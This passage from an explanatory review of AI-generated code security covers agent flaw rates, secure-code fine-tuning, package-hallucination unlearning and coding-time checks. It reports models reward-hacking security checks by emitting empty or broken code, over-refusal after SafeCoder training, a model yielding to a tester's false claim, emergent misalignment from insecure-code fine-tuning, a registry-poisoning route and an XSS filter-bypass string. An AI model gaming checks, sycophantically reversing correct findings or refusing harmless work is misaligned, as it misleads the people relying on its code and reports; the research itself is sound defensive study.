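| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | High-severity findings per changed line, relative to human code | 1.51 | 1 |
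| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | Findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.47 (agent wrote at least 99%); 0.15 (shared) | 0.12 |

Only Kraishan's figures favour the agents, and the difference is negligible per line of code. Agents did better mainly because they less often hard-coded credentials or used functions that run text as code. Kraishan searched for text patterns belonging to eight CWE classes, a method that can't detect a missing check. The sample also includes pull requests that the projects never accepted, so it only partly reflects the effect of review.

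Kraishan's results also varied by product. An insecure pattern appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for pull requests written by people, so it had far more code that could contain a mistake.

Xia and Miller ran the static analyser Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit and counted the new warnings. Their comparison accounts for differences between projects, such as how much they use agents and how many flaws they already have. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.08 to 1.21 for all findings and 1.33 to 1.70 for severe ones, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. Agents also introduced 1.10 times as many known dependency vulnerabilities per changed line in dependency files.

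Baumann and colleagues report the largest gap between agent-written and human-written code. Semgrep found one new problem per 2,100 lines when an agent wrote nearly all of a commit, and one per 8,300 when people wrote everything. When both contributed, the rate was close to that of human-only commits. Human involvement may have prevented flaws, or people may have left whole commits to agents in projects where security mattered less to them. The published rates are not adjusted for the project or the task.

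The high rate also comes from relatively little code. The overall rate was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the human rate, so the commits written almost entirely by agents can have contained at most about 6% of the lines. A few bad commits could therefore have raised their rate substantially. About 16% of the sessions came from one project, run by the maker of the logging tool.

Xia and Miller's comparison of agents with people deserves the most weight because it follows merged code and accounts for differences between projects. Their data end in May 2026, before the release of the models that made the recent gains on Veracode's test and SusVibes, so the newest models may do better.

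### Which code people give to agents

The three studies compare the code that agents and people happened to write. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that repository studies do not compare each piece of AI-written code with a human version of the same function.

Agents and people do different work, which matters when comparing their flaw rates. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector, rather than signatures, to identify AI-written code in the 1,000 top GitHub projects. AI tools mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. If agents get the less dangerous work, a similar number of flaws per line would mean they are worse at comparable tasks. This division of labour is approximate, because a detector can mistake human code for AI code and vice versa.

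*AI Code in the Wild* also found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, and attributed them to shared models rather than shared maintainers. This suggests that some of the insecure patterns seen in laboratory tests reach public code.

The repository studies also miss most logic errors, because static analysers rarely detect them. Of the ten recent cases shown on the Vibe Security Radar dashboard, at least three let someone bypass a permission check. In MyTube, for example, anyone could become an administrator by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password. If agents are especially prone to such mistakes, the studies would underestimate the risk.

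### Repairs after release

Later repairs are another indication of how much flawed code got through. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. Security fixes alone changed agent-written lines at 1.20 times the human rate, but the confidence interval (0.82 to 1.75) includes 1, so the data don't establish a difference.

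By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) suggests that agents introduce fewer bugs than their share of commits would predict. When a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file came from Claude Code only 0.33 times as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. For two other agents, the figures were 0.38 and 0.56. But this count leaves out fixes made by agents, which Xia and Miller found make up nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. The previous commit to a file may also be unrelated to the bug.

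Review may affect how much repair code needs later. Xia and Miller compared how often later commits changed or removed lines written by agents and lines written by people. The ratio of the agents' rate to the people's rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Projects that skip review may differ in other ways too, and many of the later changes had nothing to do with security.

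### AI-written code in the human group

In these studies, code usually counts as human-written if nobody found a sign of AI. This includes code that a programmer pastes from a chatbot and commits under their own name, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Suppose a share u of the supposedly human lines came from AI, with the same risk as the labelled AI lines. If the measured ratio is m, the true ratio between AI-written and human-written code is

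r = m(1 − u) / (1 − mu)

If u is 0.3, Xia and Miller's ratio rises from 1.14 to 1.21, and their ratio for severe findings rises from 1.51 to 1.93. The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share.

Comparing agents' code only with code from before language models would avoid this problem, but it would wrongly attribute to agents any changes in how people work. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared commits labelled as human from before language models with commits labelled as human from the period of coding agents, in the same 1,224 projects. The later commits differed in message length and in the number of lines added. Unlabelled AI help could explain part of this, but so could changes in how people work.

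### Experiments with programmers

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by deciding which programmers get an assistant, as two 2023 studies did. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code and more confident that their code was secure. By contrast, Sandoval and colleagues found only a small effect on security in *Lost at C*.

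Both studies tested early assistants, not agents that write whole features, so their results provide little evidence of the risk from today's tools. Overconfidence could still be a problem. Baumann and colleagues found that programmers kept 65% of an agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when the programmers and the agent shared the work. The researchers can't tell whether programmers kept more because the agent's code suited the task better or because they checked it less.

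### A tenfold rise at large firms

Apiiro, which sells tools for managing software risk, reported in September 2025 that AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month to the repositories it studied at large firms, ten times as many as six months earlier. Press coverage often shortens this to "ten times as many vulnerabilities".

The figure is a monthly total of findings in AI-generated code, not adjusted for the amount of that code. A tenfold rise in the total could mean that the firms' programmers committed ten times as much AI-written code in the later month with no change in risk per line, or that they committed twice as much and the risk per line rose fivefold. Some of the findings may also be false alarms.

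### Risk per line and total risk

Agents' code contained slightly more analyser findings per line than people's code in 2025 and early 2026, and about one and a half times as many severe ones, according to the best available estimate. Both differences could be larger for comparable tasks, because agents probably get easier work and some of the code counted as human was written by agents. The evidence doesn't support a general tenfold difference per line.

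Total risk also depends on how much code people release. Suppose a company's programmers write 100,000 lines a year with 0.12 findings per 1,000 lines, for a total of 12. If agents write those lines instead, at 1.14 times the human rate, the company gets about 13.7 findings. If agents write another 100,000 lines in addition to the programmers' code, it gets about 25.7. Of the 13.7 extra findings, 12 come from the additional code and 1.7 from its higher rate. At the rate Baumann and colleagues found for commits written almost entirely by agents, the additional code would add 47 findings.

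Programmers seem to be adding larger pieces of code with AI. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that the median AI-assisted commit on GitHub added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. Even if the risk per line were equal, a 31-line commit would have almost three times as many flaws on average as an 11-line one. Among the programmers Baumann and colleagues followed, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to more than half in recent months.

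Agents can also remove old flaws. For every 1,000 lines added, shared commits introduced 0.15 findings and fixed 0.08, a net increase of 0.07. The net increase for human-only commits was nearly the same, at 0.08. Commits written almost entirely by agents fixed flaws at the same rate as shared commits but introduced far more, for a net increase of 0.39.

The total number of flaws in released software is therefore likely to rise as agents add code, even if agents become as careful as people, unless programmers fix flaws faster than agents add them. No count yet shows how large that rise has been. The repository studies cover public projects and count warnings. Vibe Security Radar counts real vulnerabilities but misses most of those introduced by AI-written code.

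## Can models be trained to write secure code by default?

Asking for secure code in the prompt often changes little, and it can only help when someone remembers to ask. Developers can instead train a model further to write secure code without being asked, which is called secure-by-default fine-tuning. The methods differ mainly in how the model learns which code is better. It can learn from a programmer's fix, a comparison between two answers, or a score from an analyser or a test.

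### Learning from programmers' fixes

The earliest methods used pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. The two versions of `find_items` would make a good pair because they differ only in how they build the query, so a model that learns to prefer the fixed version has to learn from that difference.

In 2023, He and Vechev introduced SVEN, which steers a model towards secure code without changing the model's parameters. It learns a prefix, a series of numbers placed before the prompt. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes the training objective as contrastive, meaning that training pushes the secure and vulnerable versions apart. SVEN also has an opposite prefix that steers the model towards vulnerable code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested both prefixes in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* and found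 that 93.7% of a small model's programs passed CodeQL's checks with the secure prefix, compared with 35.2% with the opposite one.

SafeCoder, which followed in 2024, does change the model's parameters. Its security data has 465 examples from commits that fixed vulnerabilities, covering 23 CWE classes and six languages. The researchers mixed these with ordinary instructions and answers, and trained the model to prefer the corrected code in each example. Tessa and colleagues measured a secure pass rate of 89.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model, again using only CodeQL to check the code.

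These habits depend partly on how a request is worded. When Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in a prompt, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", SVEN's rate fell by 13 percentage points and SafeCoder's by eight. A user who writes that is asking for insecure code, so the drop isn't clearly a failure. Rephrasing the comments as a beginner's questions is a fairer test, and it lowered SVEN's rate by about nine points and SafeCoder's by about three.

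### Preferences and rewards

SafeCoder adds security examples to the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, which is inconvenient for developers whose models have already completed it. *ProSec* (2024) instead adds a separate stage at the end. It generates programming tasks likely to expose the finished model's weaknesses and uses them to build a training set seven times the size of SafeCoder's.

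The added stage is preference training, in which the model sees a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same request. A typical loss is

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

where s is a score that rises with the probability the model gives an answer, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the secure answer more strongly.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reference answer. The model writes several answers to a request, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first taught the model explicit security rules before using this method. They gave the model the rules relevant to each request, such as using `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load` to read a configuration file. They then sampled eight answers per request and fine-tuned the model on answers that passed their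 checks.

The reinforcement learning stage used about 78,000 requests designed to provoke insecure code and 46,000 ordinary programming problems, along with questions about security and requests for help with attacks. Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru scored the security of the code. The model soon began to give answers without any code, since these contain no vulnerabilities. The researchers therefore gave the full reward of 1 only to answers that contained secure code, with 0.8 for refusals and 0 for insecure code.

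PurpCode compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i has reward rᵢ, the training signal is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers with a positive Aᵢ become more likely. If every answer has the same reward, the model has nothing to learn from the group.

A security reward that never varies is useless because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which answers are above average. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) defines the reward as 0.6 times the score for working code plus 0.4 times a score from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit found nothing wrong with any program, so every program got the full 0.4.

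Two other projects refine the reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) scores the code with a trained vulnerability detector. It also discourages answers whose length differs greatly from what the model wrote before training, since empty code would always count as safe. A single score for a whole program doesn't show which line earned it, so *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses a second model to mark the tokens that implement a protection and gives each of them its own reward.

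Liu and colleagues compared three of the methods on the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters:

| Share of answers | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weakness found by CodeQL (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Working and secure (CWEval, Python) | 48% | 20% | 56% | 52% |
| Working (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 86.8% | 23.2% | 87.2% | 96.8% |

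SafeCoder and PurpCode almost solve the problem by the measure in the first row, but the results are very different on CWEval, in the second row, which runs each program and checks that it both works and is secure. SafeCoder lowered the CWEval score by more than half. It also made the model refuse most of the harmless requests in XSTest, which use words that sound dangerous.

PurpCode avoided this damage but improved the CWEval score by only four points. All the scores in that row are multiples of four, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and that PurpCode gained one and ProSec two. PurpCode's training may explain the small gain. It rewarded secure code and working code on separate sets of tasks, so an answer to a security task could earn the full reward even if its code didn't work.

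### Code that does less

It is easy to make insecure code pass a security check by deleting what it does. This version of `read_report` has no path traversal vulnerability:

```python
def read_report(name):
    pass
```

It also fails to read any reports. A study can miss this failure if it tests security on one set of tasks and whether code works on another, because the model may still solve the easy programming problems in the second set.

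In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) measured security and correctness on the same programs. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that don't retrain the model, using more than 2,300 Python tasks. A program counted as a success only if it passed all its unit tests and none of three static analysers found a vulnerability. On BigCodeBench, one of the two sets of tasks, SVEN and SafeCoder lowered the success rate of the models they were applied to.

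The results for one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, show how this happened. The original model wrote working but insecure code for 146 tasks, a number calculated from the paper's percentages. After SVEN training, 69 of those programs counted as secure but no longer worked. The researchers read all 69 and found that the vulnerable code had disappeared from 52. SafeCoder broke 20 programs, and the vulnerable code had also disappeared from 12 of those.

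Of the programs that were both working and secure before training, 59% stopped working after SVEN training and 28% after SafeCoder training.

Tessa and colleagues found the same gap on a different benchmark. About 65% of the outputs from SVEN and SafeCoder passed CodeQL, but only 5.8% and 3.0%, respectively, passed tests for both function and security. These exact rates are doubtful because the paper reports higher ones, 7.0% and 10.2%, under a stricter count that also requires approval from two analysers and a language model. Adding requirements can't increase the number of programs that pass. The comparison also leaves out the original models, so it doesn't show how many of the failures came from the security training. The models were small and old, and many of their programs would have failed without that training too.

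Dai and colleagues did include the original models, so their study is the stronger evidence. Its main weakness is that it still relies on static analysers to determine which programs are secure. The criticism also applies less to ProSec and PurpCode, which preserved almost all of the 14-billion-parameter model's programming ability.

### Blind spots in the analyser

A method can also seem to work because the analyser misses the remaining flaws. Dai and colleagues manually checked about 40 programs from a SVEN-trained model and found 21 vulnerable ones. Among the analysers, CodeQL had found two of the 21, Bandit three, and Bearer nine. Two language models used as judges found nearly all 21 but also flagged most of the secure programs.

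*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Between 62% and 87% of working programs failed at least one security test, and the analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those programs. The analysers caught 80% to 94% of insecure programs on another benchmark, whose tasks the researchers chose because analysers flag the solutions. An analyser's score therefore depends heavily on whether the benchmark contains the kinds of flaws it can detect.

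Missing checks are particularly hard to detect because, as *SPLASH* (2026) explains, they often leave no pattern for a rule to match. Training a model against an analyser may therefore remove the insecure patterns the analyser detects without adding the missing checks.

The same problem arises when researchers use an analyser to select training examples. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) fine-tuned several commercial models on code in which CodeQL had found no weakness. Any flaw that CodeQL missed would remain in those examples, and the model would learn it as secure code. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges that its CodeQL score is a proxy for security and adds a second benchmark that also uses another analyser.

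### Rewards from simulated attacks

Running the program and attacking it avoids some of these blind spots. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called FALCON. One model writes scripts that call the generated program with hostile input. FALCON runs them in an isolated environment and records what happens, such as which commands the program executes and which files it opens. It then applies fixed rules to these records to detect signs of a successful attack.

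FALCON first rejects misleading scripts. For example, a script might open a secret file itself, print the contents and report a leak, even though the program under test did nothing wrong. FALCON discards any script that replaces the function it is supposed to test, or in which the suspicious action didn't come from that function.

The researchers trained two small models with six security rewards. In each case, half the total reward came from tests of whether the code worked. The table shows the share of programs that were working and secure according to tests not used in training.

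| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained scoring model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyser and scoring model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and scoring model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All the models earned more of the reward they were trained on. But when the smaller model was trained with the analyser alone or the scoring model alone, its results on the separate tests eventually fell while its reward kept rising. It was learning to increase its reward without writing better code. Combining the analyser with the scoring model didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did.

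FALCON can only penalise a flaw that one of its attacks triggers. During training, a program gets the full security reward unless a rule detects a successful attack, even if none of the attack scripts ran properly. Le and colleagues chose this default to avoid punishing correct code, and they acknowledge that a model trained repeatedly against the same attacks could learn to write code that resists only those attacks.

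In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used security tests to select examples for fine-tuning. They built 679 SusVibes-style tasks from 344 real projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. A language model wrote the security tests, which check whether an attack succeeds and don't require a particular fix. The original programmers' tests are sometimes too strict, as in the Jinja task, and wrongly rejected 16.7% of secure solutions, compared with 2.8% for the new tests. Both kinds caught more than 98% of vulnerable solutions.

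The researchers then had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solve the tasks. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions that were both working and secure, and tested it on SusVibes:

| Model | Functional | Secure | Working solutions that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.9% | 2.1% | 16% |
| After fine-tuning | 28.0% | 5.9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 21.5% | 25% |

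Fine-tuning almost tripled the secure rate, but mostly because the model wrote more working code. On the benchmark's 186 tasks, working solutions rose from 24 to 52 and secure ones from four to 11. If the same share of working solutions had been secure as before, the fine-tuned model would have produced about nine secure solutions, so at most two or three came from a greater tendency to write secure code. With such small numbers, even those could be due to chance.

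Fine-tuning on solutions selected with the programmers' own tests gave nine secure solutions, compared with 11 when the new tests were used for selection. The training set selected with the programmers' tests also covered fewer tasks, so the difference is weak evidence that the new tests are better for training.

### Unlearning invented package names

Package hallucination is easier to train against because a registry can tell which names exist. Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a method called Adaptive Unlearning, which works on a finished model and generates its own training data:

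1. The model answers programming requests that tend to provoke invented package names.
2. A program extracts the package names and looks each one up in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. The model trains on its own answers, with different treatment for real names, invented names and everything else.
4. When a request stops producing inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues with the new wording.

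Suppose the model writes `pip install uvicorn asgi`. PyPI has a package called `uvicorn`, but the researchers' check found none called `asgi`. Training should make the first name more likely and the second less likely without changing how the model writes the rest of the command. The loss has a separate term for each part:

L = 1.00 × L(real names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(other tokens)

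The terms for real names and other tokens are the usual sum of −log p, where p is the probability of each token. The term for real names strengthens the model's correct choices, while the term for other tokens keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In an early version that left out the other tokens, the model became far worse at programming and some answers never ended.

For invented names, let r be the probability the model now gives a name, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss for that name is

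−log σ(−β log r) = log(1 + r^β)

where β controls the strength of the effect. With β = 1, the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. Once the name is a tenth as likely as before, the loss is below 0.1, so there is little left to gain from suppressing it further. An older method, gradient ascent, has no such limit and can damage other abilities as it keeps pushing the probability down.

The researchers tested Adaptive Unlearning on two DeepSeek-Coder models. The coding score is the average over four programming benchmarks.

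| Method | Invented names, 7B model | Coding score, 7B model | Invented names, 16B model | Coding score, 16B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.23% | 67.0 | 27.75% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.75% | 77.4 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.6 | 6.13% | 73.2 |

On the smaller model, Adaptive Unlearning was clearly the best method. On the larger one, it removed more invented names than gradient ascent but lowered programming ability by about four points, while gradient ascent barely lowered it. The larger model uses only about 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that this scatters the training signal across different parts of the model, but they didn't test this explanation.

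The test was also narrow. Training started from 20 requests, which the researchers chose because the original model answered them with both real and invented packages. The 40 test requests were rewordings of these, two for each. The results therefore show that the effect holds when requests are reworded, but they provide little evidence about new programming tasks. The selection also explains the high starting rates, so the reduction on ordinary requests may differ.

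The training had broader side effects than one would expect from the coding scores. The researchers measured how far the trained 7B model's predictions had moved from the original's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 1.42 for package recommendations and only 0.08 for code, but 0.99 for answers to general instructions.

The registry check confirms that a package name exists, but not that the package is the right one. In the paper's example, the model learns to recommend `wsgiref`, a module that comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

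An attacker could also exploit the check by registering an invented name before the check runs. The check would then count the attacker's package as real, and training would make the model recommend it more often, with nothing in the process to reveal the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues recommend using a saved copy of the registry that someone has inspected for such packages. An older copy would contain fewer of them, but it would also lack legitimate new packages, so the check would count those as invented, an error Churilov had to correct.

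### When models train on insecure code

Secure-coding datasets often contain vulnerable code as a bad example. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that training a model to produce such code can also change its behavior outside programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

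Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the requests gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms an unsuspecting user.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuning on other harmful material can also weaken a code model's refusals in areas the material doesn't cover. Even after the model had largely stopped refusing harmful requests, its internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless ones.

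This affects how developers should clean their training sets. A filter for hateful or violent text would have passed all 6,000 coding examples, so developers who fine-tune a model on code have a reason to check that code for vulnerabilities even if secure programming isn't their main concern. But they don't need to remove every vulnerable example, since the result for the security class suggests that clearly explaining why the code is insecure can prevent the wider effect. The experiment also doesn't show that insecure files make a model malicious when they are only a small part of a huge, mixed collection of public code.

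### From small models to commercial ones

Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because researchers can download and retrain them. Whether the methods would help the largest commercial models depends partly on what those models have already learned, and developers disclose little about that. The Qwen Team says it filtered some of its example answers for security. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models, but according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, it doesn't disclose exactly how that fine-tuning works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the higher scores Veracode reported in October 2026 came from secure-coding training, better reasoning or greater general ability.

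Small models can outscore large ones when a code analyser does the scoring. The 32-billion-parameter version of PurpCode passed CodeQL's checks on 94.8% of CodeLMSec tasks, compared with 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini. But the 14-billion-parameter version scored similarly high on CodeLMSec and gained only one task on CWEval, so this lead may not mean that PurpCode's working programs are safer.

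Results for models of different sizes don't show a consistent trend. Adaptive Unlearning had a worse side effect on the larger of its two models, but those models also differ in design. FALCON's advantage over the analyser was about the same at 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to predict results for a model many times larger. The most useful evidence would be a developer's published results for one of its large models before and after security training, using tests that require the code to work.

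## Which checks during coding and installation work?

Most programmers can't retrain the model they use, but they can change their requests, check the code it returns, and restrict what their computers install.

### Reminders, threat models and reviews

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov compared several such checks on the same programming tasks. According to IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*, Kabanov is a former Google security manager who founded the research lab The Weather Report. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws, initiated and paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, Kabanov's lab kept full control of the experiments and conclusions.

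Kabanov gave 200 SusVibes tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each running in its own command-line coding agent. The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for the previous generation. But only 24% to 36% of the results both worked and avoided the original flaw. For example, one agent rebuilt a feature of the web framework Starlette and brought back a path traversal flaw that the maintainers had fixed in 2023.

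Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* gives the effect of each added step:

| Added step | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| None | 24–36% |
| One-line reminder to follow best security practices | 1–8 points higher |
| Maximum reasoning effort | No gain, and half as many working solutions |
| Threat model before coding | 43–49% |
| Threat model before coding and security review afterwards | 47–56% |

The threat model made the largest difference. If the ranges cover the same four models, the threat model raised each model's rate by at least seven points. The later review raised the two ends of the range by four and seven points. The result for maximum reasoning is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a spot check.

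Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the extra checks take four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, but Checkmarx gives about twice the tokens for the threat model and 2.5 times with the review. The two accounts would agree if Checkmarx's numbers covered separate steps, since they add up to 4.5, but this is a guess.

Checkmarx also describes the baseline in two ways. *Zombie CVEs* gives 24% to 36% as the share of all tasks, while *Capability Without Security* gives it as the share of working code. The second fits better with the study's finding that 65% to 75% of working solutions had the old flaw. If a model had secure solutions for 36% of all tasks and working ones for at most 95%, no more than 62% of its working solutions could have the flaw, which is below that range. Since most of the code worked, the choice changes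 the rates by only a few points.

The first version of SusVibes also had 200 tasks, including the 21 that Endor Labs considers too strict. If Kabanov kept those, even a perfectly secure agent might have scored only about 90%. Copied or remembered fixes would raise the rates unless Kabanov removed them.

### Planned defences that never reach the code

Kabanov also found that in several failures, the agent had named the exact defence in its threat model but still wrote the vulnerable code. Checkmarx calls this an "execution gap", a term that describes the failure but not its cause.

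*SecureVibe* (2026) offers a partial explanation by examining planning, coding and testing separately. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes with the same agent software. They marked each point where a model identified a security concern, implemented a protection or tested one. On tasks that both models solved, GPT-5.6 Sol more often did each of these in a way that addressed the actual flaw. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the better security.

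A likely reason an agent drops a planned defence is that it can finish the task without it. The agent writes the feature and runs the functional tests, which pass. If nothing fails when the defence is missing, the agent isn't reminded of its plan to add it.

In that case, the plan should include a test. An agent asked to write `read_report` might note that users must not be able to read files outside the reports folder. It could turn the note into this test before writing the function:

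```python
with pytest.raises(ValueError):
    read_report("../passwords.txt")
```

The test passes only if the function rejects the path with a `ValueError`. The short version of `read_report` would fail it, so the agent would have to go back and add the defence. Such a test covers only dangers the agent has thought of, and it could still be too weak.

### Specific security requirements

A general reminder leaves the model to work out which protections a task needs. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tested whether supplying the security requirements would help. A coding agent sent each task to a server, which returned relevant rules from Farinha's own security manual but no code examples. The study used one attempt per task.

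On 59 short Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. The number that passed every functional and security test rose only from 12 to 18, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.109). A language model judged the results, so some verdicts may be wrong.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed none of the nine log injection tests without the requirements and all nine with them. The main problem in these short programs seems to have been a missing requirement, whereas Veracode attributes models' poor record on log injection to difficulty in following data through a program.

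Farinha also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on BaxBench's 28 scenarios, where real attacks determine which programs are secure:

| Advice in the prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working solutions that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Warning about the weaknesses being tested | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements made working programs safer but reduced their number, so the number of programs that both worked and were secure hardly changed. Two further runs, in which Claude Code wrote the programs, showed no gain in that number either. The warning in the last row did better, but BaxBench calls it unrealistic because a programmer would have to anticipate every flaw. On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues gained only about three points by naming the weakness, possibly because those tasks involve much larger projects.

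When given the requirements, the model failed six tasks it had passed without them. Some failures came from stricter code. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, which a real customer might want, but the test used `pass1`. Two other programs had ordinary errors. One rejected every valid expression, and the other used a password-hashing library that wasn't installed.

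### Feedback from static analysers

After the model writes code, a tool can scan it with a static analyser and send any warnings back to the model for repair. The model can fix only what the analyser reports.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, analysers caught about 5% of insecure programs on one benchmark and 80% to 94% on another. If 70 of 100 working programs were insecure and every flagged one was repaired perfectly, about 66 would still be insecure at the first detection rate, and between four and 14 at the second.

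Using the same analysers to judge the repairs hides this limit. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) used CodeQL and Bandit to evaluate code from four Claude models on 26 Python prompts. The study did not check whether the repaired programs still worked, so a repair that deleted the feature could have counted as an improvement.

Feedback from an analyser is still useful for patterns it detects well, such as SQL queries built by joining strings. Running the analyser takes little effort, and the programmer can do it after every change. Rerunning the functional tests after each repair would expose the features that repairs delete.

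### Repeated revision and AI reviewers

A programmer can also ask a model to review its code and revise it several times. Each revision may remove a flaw, but it may also add one. Let p be the share of programs that are insecure, r the chance that a revision repairs an insecure program, and a the chance that it makes a secure program insecure. After one round, the share is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

With constant rates, the share approaches a / (a + r), not zero.

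Farinha's Python tasks give a rough idea of how often revision might fix or break a program, although they compare fresh attempts, not revisions. With the requirements, 23 of the 33 programs that had failed a security test passed them all, while three of the 26 that had passed failed at least one. If every round of revision worked at those rates, the insecure share would fall from 56% to 22%, then to 16%, and level off at about 14%. In practice, later rounds would probably help less, because the flaws that survive the first round are harder to find or repair.

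False alarms make repeated revision riskier because a model may change secure code to remove a flaw that isn't there. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, independent researchers found that models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible vulnerabilities in correct, patched code. The language models that Dai and colleagues used as judges also flagged most of the secure programs they were given.

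Two cases in Checkmarx's *Unearned Confidence* show how a reviewer can mislead in either direction. Checkmarx asked Claude Opus 4.6 to assess old security fixes in OpenEMR, a medical records program. Claude rejected a fix for file uploads because an important check depended on a setting, but it overlooked that the setting is on by default and that the check accepts only approved file types. The concern had some basis, since an administrator can turn the setting off, but the fix does protect a standard installation.

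The other fix was meant to prevent cross-site scripting by removing the word "javascript" from a link. Claude pointed out that an attacker could enter this:

```text
jajavascriptvascript:alert(1)
```

The filter removes the inner "javascript", and the remaining letters form `javascript:alert(1)`. Claude suggested two ways around the filter, and Checkmarx confirmed that one worked. But when the tester falsely told Claude that the attack had failed, Claude gave a convincing explanation of why browsers would block it.

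The two cases show why a reviewer's finding needs a test. Running the attack settled the question, while further discussion led Claude to the wrong answer. Two hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate, though, and Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model.

AI reviewers can notice flaws that simpler tools miss. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Claude Code found template injection and incomplete input checks in AI-written scripts, though the researchers don't consider it a substitute for static analysis or expert review. Kabanov's results also support using a reviewer as an additional check, since a larger share of the code was both working and secure with the review than without it.

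### What a registry lookup misses

Before installing a package, a tool can ask the registry whether the name exists. This gives the wrong answer in two situations:

| | Registry has no such package | Registry has the package |
|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | False alarm, as with `cv2` | Correctly accepted |
| Model chose the wrong name | Correctly rejected | Missed |

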